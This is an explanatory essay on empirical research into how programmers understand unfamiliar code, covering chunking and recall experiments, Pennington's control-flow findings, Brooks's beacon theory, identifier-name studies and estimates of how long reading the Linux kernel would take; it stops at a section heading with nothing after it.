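# How programmers understand large unfamiliar codebases: the empirical research

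## What it means to understand a program, and why size matters

Program comprehension is the process of understanding existing code, and also the understanding that results. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, largely because it takes up so much of programmers' working lives. Levy and Feitelson's *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* cites one measurement that put it at 58 per cent of their time. The code is usually someone else's. A programmer who joins an established project faces hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and has to change a small part of them without breaking the rest. Researchers want to know how programmers do this, and how much of such a system anyone really understands.

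### Source code, functions and calls

Source code is the text that programmers write to make a computer do something. The processor runs only machine code, which is strings of ones and zeros. In the survey *Program Comprehension*, Siegmund gives 0000 0100 1100 1011 as an example and points out how hard it would be to remember what it means. Assembly language replaced such strings with abbreviations like `add`, and higher-level languages let programmers write something close to "if a = 1 then t1 = t2 + t3", which a separate program translates into machine code. People therefore read and change the higher-level text, and much of it, such as sensible names and comments (notes that the computer ignores), is there only for human readers.

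Programmers divide source code into functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and usually return a result. When one function calls another by name, the computer runs the second function, then continues the first from where it left off. Here is an invented function for a library that charges for late books, written in pseudocode, which imitates a programming language in ordinary words.

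```
 1  (note: all amounts are in pence)
 2  function late_fee(member, days_late):
 3      if days_late is less than 1:
 4          return 0
 5      if member.age is less than 16:
 6          daily_rate = 5
 7      otherwise:
 8          daily_rate = 20
 9      fee = days_late × daily_rate
10      if fee is more than 600:
11          fee = 600
12      new_debt = member.debt + fee
13      if new_debt is more than 1000:
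14          member.blocked = yes
15          send_letter(member, new_debt)
16      otherwise:
17          member.blocked = no
18      member.debt = new_debt
19      return fee
20  end of function
```

A twelve-year-old who already owes 970 pence brings a book back ten days late. Line 3 does not apply to her. Line 6 sets her rate at 5 pence a day, so line 9 makes the fee 50 pence, which is under the limit of 600. Her debt is now 1,020 pence. Because that is over 1,000, line 14 blocks her from borrowing and line 15 calls another function to send a letter. The original function then returns 50.

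These lines have nine possible paths. A book returned on time follows one, and a late book follows one of the other eight, depending on three two-way choices (child or adult, over the limit or under it, blocked or not). A patient reader can trace all nine in a few minutes, with no training beyond the paragraph above. Levy and Feitelson say an expert can be expected to understand a single function of average complexity this thoroughly, checking every possible path, knowing what each variable means and predicting the output for a given input.

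The difficulty starts at line 15, where the reader has to open `send_letter` to know what happens. That function may call another to look up an address, which may call several more. Each independent two-way choice doubles the number of possible paths, so thirty choices produce over a billion, and nobody understands a large program by following every path.

### Layers and flows

Functions are the smallest of the five layers into which Levy and Feitelson divide a software system. A class groups functions with the data they share: the library program might keep `late_fee` in a class called Member, along with the age, the debt and the block on borrowing. A package is a collection of classes that together do one job, such as everything to do with loans, and that programmers can reuse elsewhere. A subsystem is a part that people install and run in a place of its own, so the program on the librarian's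 desk and the program on the central server would be two subsystems. The system is the whole thing, though people disagree about where a system ends. (Does the library's include the address database that the council runs?)

Real projects fit this scheme loosely. Some of the professionals Levy and Feitelson interviewed objected to the word "package". Most of the Linux kernel is written in C, which has no classes, so a file of functions with some shared data serves the same purpose. Kernel developers also use "subsystem" differently, to mean an area of the code such as networking or memory management, and all of those areas run together on one machine.

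Besides layers, which describe how the code is arranged, a system has flows, which are the routes that control takes from one piece of code to another when something happens. In the library, a flow might begin when a librarian scans a returned book, cross to the server as a network message, pass through the loans package, reach `late_fee` and finish with a letter. No single file contains this flow, so someone who wants to know what happens when a book comes back late has to piece it together from a few functions in each of several places.

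### How long it would take to read the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It divides a computer's processor time and memory among other programs, and it controls the disks, screens and network cards. Its source code is public, and on 30 June 2026 the technology writer sk counted 43,179,595 lines across all files in the first test release of version 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*).

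A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would read 28,800 lines a day. Reading the whole kernel would take 1,499 days, or about six years at 250 working days a year.

This estimate is crude, too high in some ways and too low in others. Only about 32.4 million of the lines are code; most of the others are comments and blank lines, and leaving them out brings the time down to four and a half years. Some of the code also needs little reading. The driver for AMD graphics chips (a driver is the code that operates one kind of device) has some 6.35 million lines, many of them in generated lists of addresses and settings inside the chip, which no one would read from end to end. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still runs the project, said such lists made up a third of the changes in the first test release of version 7.4, and his advice was to "just ignore the noise" (Larabel,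 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*). But reading one line a second is skimming. By line 13 of `late_fee`, a reader already has to remember the rate, the limit and the old debt. At five seconds a line, which is still fast for unfamiliar code, the six years become thirty.

Line counts for the Linux kernel also differ by tool. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* credits its figure to a counting program called cloc, but when sk ran cloc, it counted only 40.4 million lines, mainly because it skips one type of file that describes hardware. The 43 million comes from counting every line of every file. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* also uses cloc and gives 41.6 million lines for November 2026. Compared with the earlier cloc count of 40.4 million, this shows that the kernel has grown since July.

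The kernel also grows while someone is reading it. It gained about 563,000 lines, or twenty days' reading, between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2, and a new version comes out roughly every nine weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports slower growth, about 400,000 lines every two months, and notes that the source had doubled in a decade. At these rates, a person reading 7.2 million lines a year would need between nine and eleven years to catch up, instead of the six it would take if the kernel stopped growing.

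Even that is generous to the reader, because growth doesn't count the lines that developers delete or rewrite after the reader has finished them. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, took in 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. Over nine weeks that is about 300 changes a day. The rate is also rising. Each version begins with a merge window, about two weeks when the project accepts most of the new work. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* lists 7,620 changes in the window for version 3.1, in 2011, and 19,671 for version 7.4. Torvalds attributes most of the latest jump to work prompted by AI tools.

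Nobody reads a large system this way, and perhaps nobody needs to. Levy and Feitelson describe how Kulkarni, who wanted to understand a 500,000-line system in order to reuse it, eventually found about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding all of it. At a line a second, those lines take less than a day to read instead of seventeen days, but finding them was the hard part. The kernel may well have a similar core, since, according to sk, most of its growth comes from drivers and very little from the code for scheduling and memory management.

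Researchers disagree about whether understanding a large system is a different activity from understanding a short piece of code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, who watched professionals maintain large systems in the 1990s, treated the two as points on one scale. Levy and Feitelson think they are different activities. On their view, a reader understands a function by knowing the programming language and how the author used it, whereas understanding a system depends on abstractions and the reasons behind the design, which may not be in the code at all. If they are right, results from twenty-line experiments apply only partly to the kernel. Sulír, in *Program Comprehension*, a short review of the literature, assumes that no programmer can understand the whole of a complicated system and that programmers must rely on partial understanding, built up as the work requires.

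### Saying what code does, explaining it, and changing it

Sulír uses Biggerstaff and colleagues' definition, under which a person comprehends a program when they understand its structure, its behaviour and its connection to the application domain, the part of the world the program is about (here, libraries and their members). The person then has a mental model, an internal picture of what the program does and how its parts work together. Programmers build this model in two main ways. In top-down comprehension, they start with an expectation of what the program does and look for code that confirms or refutes it. In bottom-up comprehension, they read individual statements and group them into larger and larger units of meaning.

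A mental model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so it helps to distinguish three abilities. The first is saying what a piece of code does. `late_fee` charges members for late books and blocks anyone who owes more than ten pounds, and a librarian who had used the program for a month could tell you that without having seen the code. Programmers call this black-box understanding. The second, white-box understanding, is explaining how the code does it, as in the case of the twelve-year-old above.

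Changing the code safely is a separate ability. If the library wants to raise the maximum fee from 600 pence to 1,200, editing lines 10 and 11 takes seconds, but whether the change is safe depends on code elsewhere. The receipt printer, for example, might leave room for only three digits. Line 17 could cause a more serious problem. Another function might block a member who reports a stolen card. If whoever has the card then returns a book one day late, the debt is small, so line 17 lifts the block. A reader could trace all nine routes correctly and never suspect this fault, because it lies in how two functions use the same data.

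The abilities also need not be acquired in a fixed order. Someone who has been told that the children's rate is now 6 pence can correct line 6 with little risk, even without knowing what `send_letter` does.

Software maintenance is the work done on a program after its first release, such as fixing faults, adding features and supporting new hardware. It accounts for most of a system's development costs, according to Levy and Feitelson. Sulír remarks that the term covers practically all software development, because creating software and modifying it are so hard to tell apart. A legacy system is an old one that people still depend on, often after its original programmers have gone. Old code that no one depends on is easier to deal with because it can be deleted. Linux Magazine reports that the drivers developers deleted for Linux 7.2 included an unused one for a speech synthesiser that dated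 from 1991.

### The kinds of evidence

No single type of study can cover all of this, because too many factors can distort a measurement of comprehension. Siegmund and her colleagues found 39 of them in published experiments, including the programming language, the editing tools, and the participants' experience and motivation. Testing two settings of each factor in every combination, with five people per combination, would take 2³⁹ × 5 participants, about 2.7 trillion. Researchers can instead control nearly everything, as Hanenberg did when he built a new programming language and editing tool for one experiment, but then the result may not hold for ordinary languages and tools. Or they can watch professionals at real work and accept noisier data. Most of the early studies used programs that are tiny by present standards.

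The evidence runs from experiments on a screenful of code to the records of entire projects:

- Memory experiments show which lines programmers store together as a single unit, judging by what they can write down after a short look.
- Reading experiments, some of them with cameras that follow the eyes, show which cues people look for in code and in what order they take it in.
- Tests of understanding measure how quickly and correctly people answer questions about code, and so let researchers check whether numbers computed from the code predict its difficulty.
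- Think-aloud studies, in which programmers talk while they change unfamiliar code, bring out the guesses and wrong turns behind a change, or at least those that people put into words.
- Interviews and field observation show how professionals cope with whole systems, though usually from a small number of people.
- Navigation records, which log the places in the code that a developer visits, allow researchers to test whether a theory can predict the next place.
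- Studies of feature location show how well people and tools find the code behind a behaviour that a user can see.
- Architecture recovery extracts the connections between parts from the code itself, and shows how far the structure that developers believe in matches the one they have.
- Repository records, the stored history of who changed what, show how many people have worked on each part of a project, which is a fair but imperfect guide to how many understand it.

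## Memory experiments: how programmers group lines into larger units

A programmer who understands `late_fee` remembers its twenty lines in groups. Lines 5 to 8 become "choose the daily rate", lines 10 and 11 become "cap the fee", and lines 12 to 17 become "block anyone who owes too much". Psychologists call each group a chunk, meaning several items that a person holds in memory as one meaningful unit. George Miller suggested in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, more or less regardless of how much each one contains, so a reader who packs more into each chunk can think about more of a program at once. The units that readers build up in bottom-up comprehension are chunks.

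The method for testing this idea came from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon let players look at a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. So their advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, where a beginner saw one piece at a time, and not from better memory in general. In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (1981), McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues list similar advantages for experts in Go, bridge, music, electronics and physics.

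### Normal and scrambled programs

A program with its lines shuffled is the programming equivalent of a random chess position. In an experiment that Ben Shneiderman published in 1976, Mao-Hsian Ho gave 79 people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, two FORTRAN programs of about 20 lines each, one in working order and one with its lines shuffled. People memorised each program and then wrote down what they could remember. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, report that the non-programmers did about equally badly on both, while the professionals did badly on the shuffled program and very well on the working one.

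The professionals' mistakes did not change what the program did. They swapped statements whose order made no difference, or renamed a variable (a named value) throughout, for example writing `charge` for `fee` on every line. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that the professionals had remembered what the program did and rewritten the code from that, rather than memorising the listing.

The experiment's working and shuffled listings were different programs, so one may have been harder than the other. McKeithen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing half of each group a 31-line program in working order and the other half the same program scrambled. They tested 24 beginners who were just starting a course in the language, 23 students who had just finished it, and six experts who taught it. Everyone had five rounds, each with two minutes to read the program and three minutes to write it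 from memory. They scored a point for every line that was word for word right and in the correct order relative to the others.

Experts recalled more than beginners from the working version, but there was no reliable difference between them on the scrambled one. By the last round every expert could write down the two lines that start a loop inside another loop, a standard way to read a table of numbers into memory. None of the beginners had the first of those lines, and only 17 per cent had the second. ("Every expert" here means three people, since only six took part and half of them saw the scrambled version.)

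In the chess studies, most of the experts' advantage appeared after the first look and then shrank, but with the program it grew from round to round. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that a chess player can take in a board at a glance, but that even an expert programmer needs several readings to work out what the parts of a program do.

### What the chunks contain

McKeithen and colleagues ran another experiment to find out what experts' chunks are made of. They used reserved words, such as IF and WHILE, which have a fixed meaning in a programming language. Twenty-two people learned 21 of these words from cards and then recited the whole set 25 times, mostly starting from a different word each time. The researchers counted a few words as a chunk if a person said them together in every recital.

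Beginners used the same tricks people use to memorise any list. One grouped the words by first letter and length, and another seems to have strung them into a story, with parts like TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE. The experts grouped words by what they do in a program. All eight experts kept CASE next to OF. Seven kept IF, THEN and ELSE together, compared with one of the eight beginners. Surprisingly, the experts did not group the words more tightly or deeply than anyone else, at least by the researchers' measures. They differed from the others in basing their groups on programming, which made their groups similar to one another's.

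McKeithen and colleagues found a correlation between skill and a certain way of organising words, but they said explicitly that this doesn't prove the organisation produces the skill.

An experiment by Beth Adelson, also from 1981, comes closer to real code. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) describes how Adelson repeatedly showed programmers fifteen lines in random order and looked at how they arranged the lines in recall. The lines came from three five-line routines, but they could also be sorted into five sets of three lines with similar grammar. Experts grouped the lines by routine, then grouped the routines by how they worked rather than by what they were for.

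Other researchers tried the same methods on new material, and their results mostly agree. In *A comparison of the organizational strategies of multilingual computer programmers* (1988), 27 people learned sixteen reserved words from four languages, which they could group by language or by concept. Grouping by concept helped the experts. In *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, Freeman tested how well six professionals, ten students and nine people who had never programmed recalled material about faults in programs. The professionals recalled items in significantly larger chunks than the students did, but they did not recall significantly more items or recall them significantly faster. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference could easily be chance. The evidence that professionals recall larger chunks seems firmer than the evidence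 that they remember more.

### Shneiderman and Mayer's model

Shneiderman and Mayer built a general model of programming on results like Ho's. They divide a programmer's long-term knowledge into two kinds. Semantic knowledge consists of ideas that hold in any language, such as how to add up a list or find the larger of two values. Syntactic knowledge covers the details of one language, such as Pascal's requirement for a semicolon between statements. People acquire semantic knowledge by solving problems and connecting new ideas to old ones, but they learn syntactic knowledge by rote and forget it easily. This would explain why a second language is usually much easier to learn than the first, unless it rests on very different concepts.

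A reader uses syntactic knowledge to decode the text, and semantic knowledge to build what Shneiderman and Mayer call the internal semantics, a layered description of what the program does. For `late_fee`, the bottom layer consists of facts about single statements, and the top layer is "charges members for late books". The layers are partly independent, so a reader can understand the program's purpose without knowing all the details, or follow every detail without understanding the purpose. A reader who has built this description can explain the program or rewrite it in another language, but may not be able to recite the code.

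The model predicts that anything that helps people form chunks will help them understand. Shneiderman and Mayer tested this with comments. They gave two groups of 30 students the same 26-line program. One group's copy had a five-line description at the top, and the other's had comments scattered throughout, each restating the next line or two. The students with the overview remembered more of the program and were better at changing it, at least in the two harder of the three tasks.

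The results for modular programs, which divide the work among separate functions, were less consistent. Ten students who read a well-divided program averaged 89.5 out of 100 on a comprehension test, compared with 77.3 for ten who read the same program in one piece and 67.9 for ten whose copy was divided arbitrarily. In another class, which used a different machine, the averages were 47.8, 60.8 and 57.8 in the same order, so the well-divided version scored lowest. Shneiderman and Mayer blame the teaching, because the instructor had hardly covered subroutines, the functions of that language. They may be right, but their model is hard to refute because it can fit both outcomes.

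### Programming plans and rules of discourse

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich argued that experts have two types of programming knowledge. They know programming plans, which are standard code patterns they recognise as units. They also know rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans into a program, such as giving a variable a name that matches its contents.

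Suppose a librarian types in the day's late fees one by one, then 9999 to finish, and the program prints their average. Here is an invented version that follows the usual plans.

```
1  total = 0
2  count = 0
3  read fee
4  repeat while fee is not 9999:
5      total = total + fee
6      count = count + 1
7      read fee
8  print total ÷ count
```

Lines 1 and 5 form a running-total plan, and lines 2 and 6 form a counter plan. Each plan sets a starting value and updates it, and both are part of a larger plan for computing an average. The next version also computes an average.

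```
1  total = −9999
2  count = −1
3  repeat:
4      read fee
5      total = total + fee
6      count = count + 1
7  until fee is 9999
8  print total ÷ count
```

If the librarian types 50, 30 and 9999, the first program adds the two fees and prints their average, 40. The second program also adds 9999 to the total and counts it as a third fee, but it still prints 40 because the total started at −9999 and the count at −1. An experienced programmer probably reads the first program in seconds but gets stuck at line 1 of the second.

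Soloway and Ehrlich used such differences in two ways. In the fill-in-the-blank study, they removed a line and asked people to supply it. If line 1 were missing from the programs above, someone relying on the running-total plan would write `total = 0`, which is right for the first program and wrong for the second. In tests of this kind, Soloway and his colleagues did not tell people what the program was for, so people had to rely on the surrounding code and their own habits. Novices' answers varied widely, while advanced programmers tended to give the same answer, usually the one that fit the plan.

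In the recall study, people had to memorise short pieces of code and reproduce them word for word. Siegmund reports that experienced programmers relied on the conventions and were as slow as beginners with code that broke those conventions. This is a subtler test than scrambling, which turns a program into nonsense. Code that departs from the usual plans can still be correct, so the experts were not just reacting to a broken program. Soloway and Ehrlich took the two studies as support for both types of knowledge.

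### Pennington's test of plans against order of execution

Nancy Pennington, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought this left open the main question of whether programmers use plans to organise what they remember of a particular program. They may know hundreds of plans and notice when code departs from them, but they might still organise their memory by control flow, the order in which the computer carries out the statements. Control flow needs very little stock knowledge, because most programs consist of only three basic forms: sequences, loops, and choices between alternatives.

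The two accounts differ on which lines a reader stores close together. In the plan-like program above, `total = 0` and `total = total + fee` belong to one plan, although the start of the loop lies between them. `total = 0` belongs with `read fee` on line 3 by control flow, because both are in the opening sequence. Pennington distinguished the accounts using priming, an effect in which people respond faster to an item if they have just seen another item that they have stored close to it. She showed people single lines, asked whether each had been in the program they had studied, and timed the answers to see which kind of preceding line sped them up.

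Pennington's participants were 80 professional programmers with around ten years' professional experience on average. Half worked in FORTRAN and half in COBOL, a language for business programs. Each studied eight 15-line fragments from programs then in use at Chicago-area organisations, for four and a half minutes per fragment, with questions and memory tests in between. She balanced the pairs of lines for distance in the text, similar grammar and repeated names, because any of these could produce priming by itself.

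People recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster when the line before it came from the same control-flow unit than when it came from the same plan. Correct answers took 2.67 seconds on average, so the gain was only about four per cent, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in a test of whether it would generalise to other lines of code. But among the quarter of programmers who understood the fragments best, the gain was 237 milliseconds. If experts relied on plans and control flow mainly helped weaker readers, the best readers should have shown a smaller gain than the others.

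Answers to her yes-or-no questions pointed the same way. The examples below adapt her questions to the average-fee program.

| What the question was about | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single operation | Does `total` start at zero? | 15% |
| Order of execution | Does the program count the final 9999 as a fee? | 21% |
| Data flow (which values affect which others) | Does `count` affect the number printed? | 28% |
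| State (what must be true at a given moment) | Is the value of `fee` known when the loop ends? | 30% |
| Function (what the program is for) | Does the program work out an average? | 34% |

Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives an error rate of 50 per cent, so 34 per cent is a poor result for professionals with 15 lines to understand. Pennington had expected readers to grasp function and data flow first. She concluded instead that they first divide a program into sequences, loops and choices, and only later work out what it is for, because that usually requires connecting lines from different places.

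The language made some difference, with FORTRAN programmers doing better on order of execution and COBOL programmers on data flow. In COBOL, the body of a loop is often elsewhere in the text, so the order of the lines is a worse guide to the order in which they run. Pennington said she couldn't tell whether programmers organise memory by control flow because minds work that way or because the languages and training of the time emphasised it.

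### A longer program, and a reason to change it

Fifteen lines without context may force people to read from the bottom up. So Pennington invited back the 40 programmers who had scored in the top and bottom quarters, and gave them a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to track the space for electrical cables in a building's design. They studied it for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered 20 questions. They then had 30 minutes to make a change she described, after which they wrote another summary and answered 20 more questions. Half of them thought aloud while they worked.

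After the study period, the results resembled those from the short fragments. People did best on order of execution, with data flow close behind, and made more errors about what the program was for. Of the statements in their summaries, 57 per cent described procedures, 30 per cent described data and 13 per cent described the program's purpose.

After the modification, the pattern reversed. People made the fewest errors on data flow and function and more on order of execution, where accuracy seems to have fallen as the rest improved. The change was more extreme among those who thought aloud, although their overall accuracy was about the same.

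To explain this, Pennington borrowed a distinction that Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch had drawn for ordinary reading. The reader of a program builds two mental models. The program model (Pennington's word was "textbase") represents the code's steps in the order they execute, such as reading a record, comparing it with a table and adding a number to a total. The situation model represents what the code is about, in this case cables that fill up the space in a building. People build the program model first, and the situation model depends on it, because they need to know what happens before they can ask why. This fits the summaries, in which people mostly used words like "file" and "search" to describe procedures and words like "cable" to describe purpose.

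Pennington favours the modification task over extra time as the cause of the shift, because thinking aloud strengthened the shift without adding time. This evidence alone would leave me less sure, because every participant made the modification, so no group spent the extra half hour only reading.

 The shift itself is clear, but its cause is not.

Pennington also analysed the comments of the 20 experienced professionals who thought aloud while studying the program, to see what separated good readers from poor ones. In her final report on the project, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), she describes how the best readers kept moving between the code and the building. They would work out a procedure, restate it in terms of cables, and go back to the code if the restatement made no sense. Poor readers concentrated on one or the other. Some followed the listing in great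 detail and rarely asked why it did anything. Others guessed the program's purpose from a variable name or a single action, in a few cases inventing rather fanciful stories.

Pennington's results are compatible with programmers using plans. Soloway and Ehrlich tested whether programmers know plans and expect code to follow them, while Pennington tested how programmers organise a program in memory after a short reading. A reader may build the program model from control flow, then use plans to connect the scattered lines that compute a total. Later researchers combined these accounts with the top-down use of beacons (cues in the code that signal what it does) into an integrated model.

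### What recall measures

Recall is an odd way to measure understanding, since programmers at work can look at the code whenever they like. Shneiderman and Mayer acknowledged that researchers still had to show that recall measures comprehension. Their best evidence that it does was the comment experiment, in which the group that remembered more also made better changes.

Other results show that recall can improve without understanding. Pennington cites an experiment by Schmidt in which programmers studied meaningful code, code with a proper structure but no meaning, and lines in random order. They remembered more of the meaningless structured code than of the random lines. So when experts do better on a working program than on a scrambled one, part of their advantage may come from familiar grammar. Guessing may also contribute. An expert who remembers a BEGIN knows that an END must follow,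 and can write one down without having noticed it.

Strict marking causes the opposite error, underestimating what a programmer understood. McKeithen and colleagues gave points only for lines recalled word for word. A programmer who understood everything but renamed one variable throughout, as Ho's professionals did, would have lost a point for every line containing it.

Pennington's questions test understanding more directly, but she too made people answer without the listing. On the 200-line program, after she corrected for guessing, the better readers got about 40 per cent wrong and the weaker ones about 60 per cent. She didn't find these error rates alarming in themselves, because the same people might have answered correctly with the code in front of them. She was more concerned about whether they knew how much they had missed. She hadn't measured their confidence, but some who thought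 aloud seemed to her quite sure of themselves.

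## Reading experiments: hypotheses, familiar cues and eye movements

Pennington's programmers did not know what a fragment was for until they had read it, but programmers at work usually know something in advance, even if only the program's name or the complaint they are investigating. Ruven Brooks built a theory of program comprehension on this prior knowledge in papers published in 1977 and 1983. His theory is the best-known account of top-down comprehension.

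### Brooks's theory

In Brooks's view, a programmer translates a real-world problem into code through one or more intermediate stages, and a reader has to reconstruct that translation. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes how readers do this.

A programmer who knows libraries and has to work on a program called `overdue_report` can form what Brooks called a primary hypothesis from the name alone, here that the program prints a list of late books. That leads to smaller hypotheses, such as that the program must read the loans, pick out the late ones and print them. It may also sort them, since librarians probably want to chase the worst cases first. The programmer follows one of these hypotheses down to the details before turning to the next. Which one they choose depends on the job, so someone fixing the column widths on the printout may never look at how the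 program reads the loans.

The reader stops splitting a hypothesis when it is specific enough to check against the code. "It puts the loans in order" is specific enough because sorting code has a familiar form, two nested loops containing a comparison of two items and a swap. Brooks called such a cue a beacon. The reader scans the program for it and finds this function, invented for illustration.

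```
1  function prepare(loans):
2      n = number of loans
3      repeat n times:
4          for i from 1 to n − 1:
5              if loans[i].days_late is less than loans[i + 1].days_late:
6                  spare = loans[i]
7                  loans[i] = loans[i + 1]
8                  loans[i + 1] = spare
```

`loans[i]` means the loan at position i in the list. Lines 6 to 8 swap two neighbouring loans, saving the first in `spare` before line 7 overwrites it. If three books are 3, 10 and 5 days late, the first pass moves the 3 to the end, giving 10, 5, 3, and the later passes change nothing.

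A reader who knows the cue doesn't have to work through any of that. They see the loops, the comparison and the swap, tie those lines to the hypothesis, and go back to another hypothesis they haven't checked yet. While scanning, they may also notice a strong beacon for something else, such as a call to the printer, and remember it for later. According to the theory, they fully understand the program when they have matched every hypothesis to code and accounted for every line.

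A beacon is only evidence, though, and can mislead. Tiemens points out that a swap may be part of a sort or an undo command. It may also be part of this version of `prepare`.

```
1  function prepare(loans):
2      n = number of loans
3      for i from 1 to n ÷ 2, rounded down:
4          spare = loans[i]
5          loans[i] = loans[n + 1 − i]
6          loans[n + 1 − i] = spare
```

This function has a loop and a three-line swap but no comparison, and it only reverses the list. If the loans arrive with the shortest delay first, the result is the same as the sort's. A reader who expects a sort, sees the swap and runs the program once on such a list will wrongly conclude that the function sorts. Tiemens doubts that people recover easily from this kind of mistake, because they can rarely think of many alternative hypotheses and tend to keep reinterpreting the code to fit the one they have.

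Brooks also wanted to explain why some programs are harder to understand than others. One reason is that languages differ in how easily a reader can confirm a hypothesis. In Pascal, one line can declare PI a constant equal to 3.1415, and a reader who finds that line can stop looking. A COBOL reader who finds PI set to 3.1415 at the top of the program still has to check that nothing changes it further down. The program's subject matters too, since few readers know enough nuclear physics to guess what a nuclear physics program should contain.

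This seems to conflict with Pennington, whose readers worked out the order of execution before the purpose. Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference, since her fragments came without context. Shaft and Vessey (1998), in *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge*, say that programmers generally read in a more top-down way when they know the application domain and in a more bottom-up way when they don't, although only certain programmers switch. Researchers also disagree about whether Brooks's theory is top-down or bottom-up. O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, notes that Robson and colleagues called it bottom-up, on the grounds that the first hypothesis comes from beacons in the code, and argues that they misread him.

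### Tests of beacons

Susan Wiedenbeck tested beacons with the recall method in experiments from 1986, on the assumption that people remember best the lines that matter most to their understanding. Tiemens gives the results:

| | Beacon lines recalled | Other lines recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Experts remembered beacon lines significantly better than other lines, and significantly better than novices did. Novices appeared to remember the other lines better, but that difference was not significant and has a simple explanation. They mostly remembered the top of the program, while the beacons were deep inside it, and lines containing only BEGIN or END counted as other lines. Experts sometimes remembered seeing a sort but not which kind, as one would expect if they had recognized the sort from the beacon and then stopped reading closely.

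In this and other early experiments, the researchers decided which lines were beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, tried to find out which lines readers themselves treat as cues. They used binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating.

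In their first experiment, 45 programmers saw single lines in random order, some of them from an unrelated program, and rated from one to six how likely each was to come from a binary search. The top-rated line was the one that named the function `binarysearch`. Lines that carry out the search got higher ratings when the variables had descriptive names, as in `mid = (high + low) ÷ 2`, than when they were called m, x and y. Advanced programmers rated the single-letter versions lower than intermediate programmers did. Crosby and colleagues suggest that the advanced programmers had seen enough programs to know that any program might average two numbers. Novices gave all the lines similar ratings.

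Another 30 programmers, all intermediate or advanced, had to say which of three programs each line came from. The intermediates got 63 per cent of the binary-search lines right and the advanced programmers 66 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The advanced group was much faster. But people most reliably identified the two lines that contained the word `binarysearch`, so part of this result comes from reading that word.

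The third experiment used an eye tracker, which recorded where people were looking 60 times a second. Eye-tracking researchers usually assume that people look at a word for as long as they are thinking about it. Nineteen people, nine of them with only one semester of programming, read a binary search to understand it. The novices spread their attention fairly evenly over the different kinds of statement. The experienced readers concentrated on the complex statements, after adjusting for the amount of text in each category.

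Crosby and colleagues conclude that complex statements are beacons for experienced readers, but I don't think the eye movements settle this. One line in the program was unusual for a binary search, and experienced readers looked at it for longer than novices did. A long look may mean that a reader has found something informative, or that something is odd and needs working out. Brooks's beacons are supposed to reduce the amount of reading needed, so the statements that take the most reading are strange candidates. The researchers partly allow for this by separating quick cues, such as comments and meaningful names, from slow ones, such as the central calculation.

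### Names as cues

Brooks's example of a beacon was a pattern of statements, but many cues are names. According to Crosby and colleagues, Gellenbeck and Cook (1991) showed that meaningful procedure and variable names also help comprehension. A programmer who sees a function called `bubbleSort` expects a swap before reading any of its code.

The most careful measurement comes from Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*. An identifier is a name that the programmer chooses, such as the name of a variable or function. There are psychological arguments both for short names, since people remember lists of short strings more easily than lists of long ones, and for full words, since people can recognise them whole and group them into chunks. The researchers had 72 professional developers look for faults in 15-line functions, through a window that showed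 seven lines at a time. Each function came in three versions, with names that were full words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or single letters.

With full words, developers found 0.78 faults a minute, compared with 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for letters, so they were about 19 per cent faster with words. The median time to find a fault was 84 seconds with words and 99 or 100 seconds with the other two. Abbreviations were not measurably better than letters.

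The researchers also asked people to find syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. The names made no significant difference in this task, which suggests that words helped with meaning and not just with the mechanics of reading. They give the example of a login function that fetches the stored username and password, then mistakenly compares the typed password with the stored username. The mistake is easier to notice when the variables are called `password` and `user` than when they are called `p` and `u1`.

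The test favored short names in one respect, because each function began with comments explaining what every variable stood for, which few programmers get at work. People who had letters or abbreviations spent more time going back to those comments. However, the sample was selective. Of the 221 people who started, 135 finished, and the researchers excluded 63 of those for reasons such as inexperience, distraction or too many failed attempts.

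Other experiments mostly agree about full words but not about abbreviations. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues asked over 100 programmers to describe pieces of code, and found that abbreviations worked nearly as well as words. Hofmeister and colleagues think the results differ because of how the words were shortened. Lawrie and colleagues shortened `isPrimeNumber` to `isPriNum`, which a reader can still guess, but few people would get `request` from `rqs`. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* describes an online test in which 88 Java developers found faults about 14 per cent faster with longer, more descriptive names than with short, vaguer ones. With the descriptive names, they spent more time on the lines before the fault and changed reading direction less often. Again the advantage disappeared for syntax errors.

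### The order in which people read code

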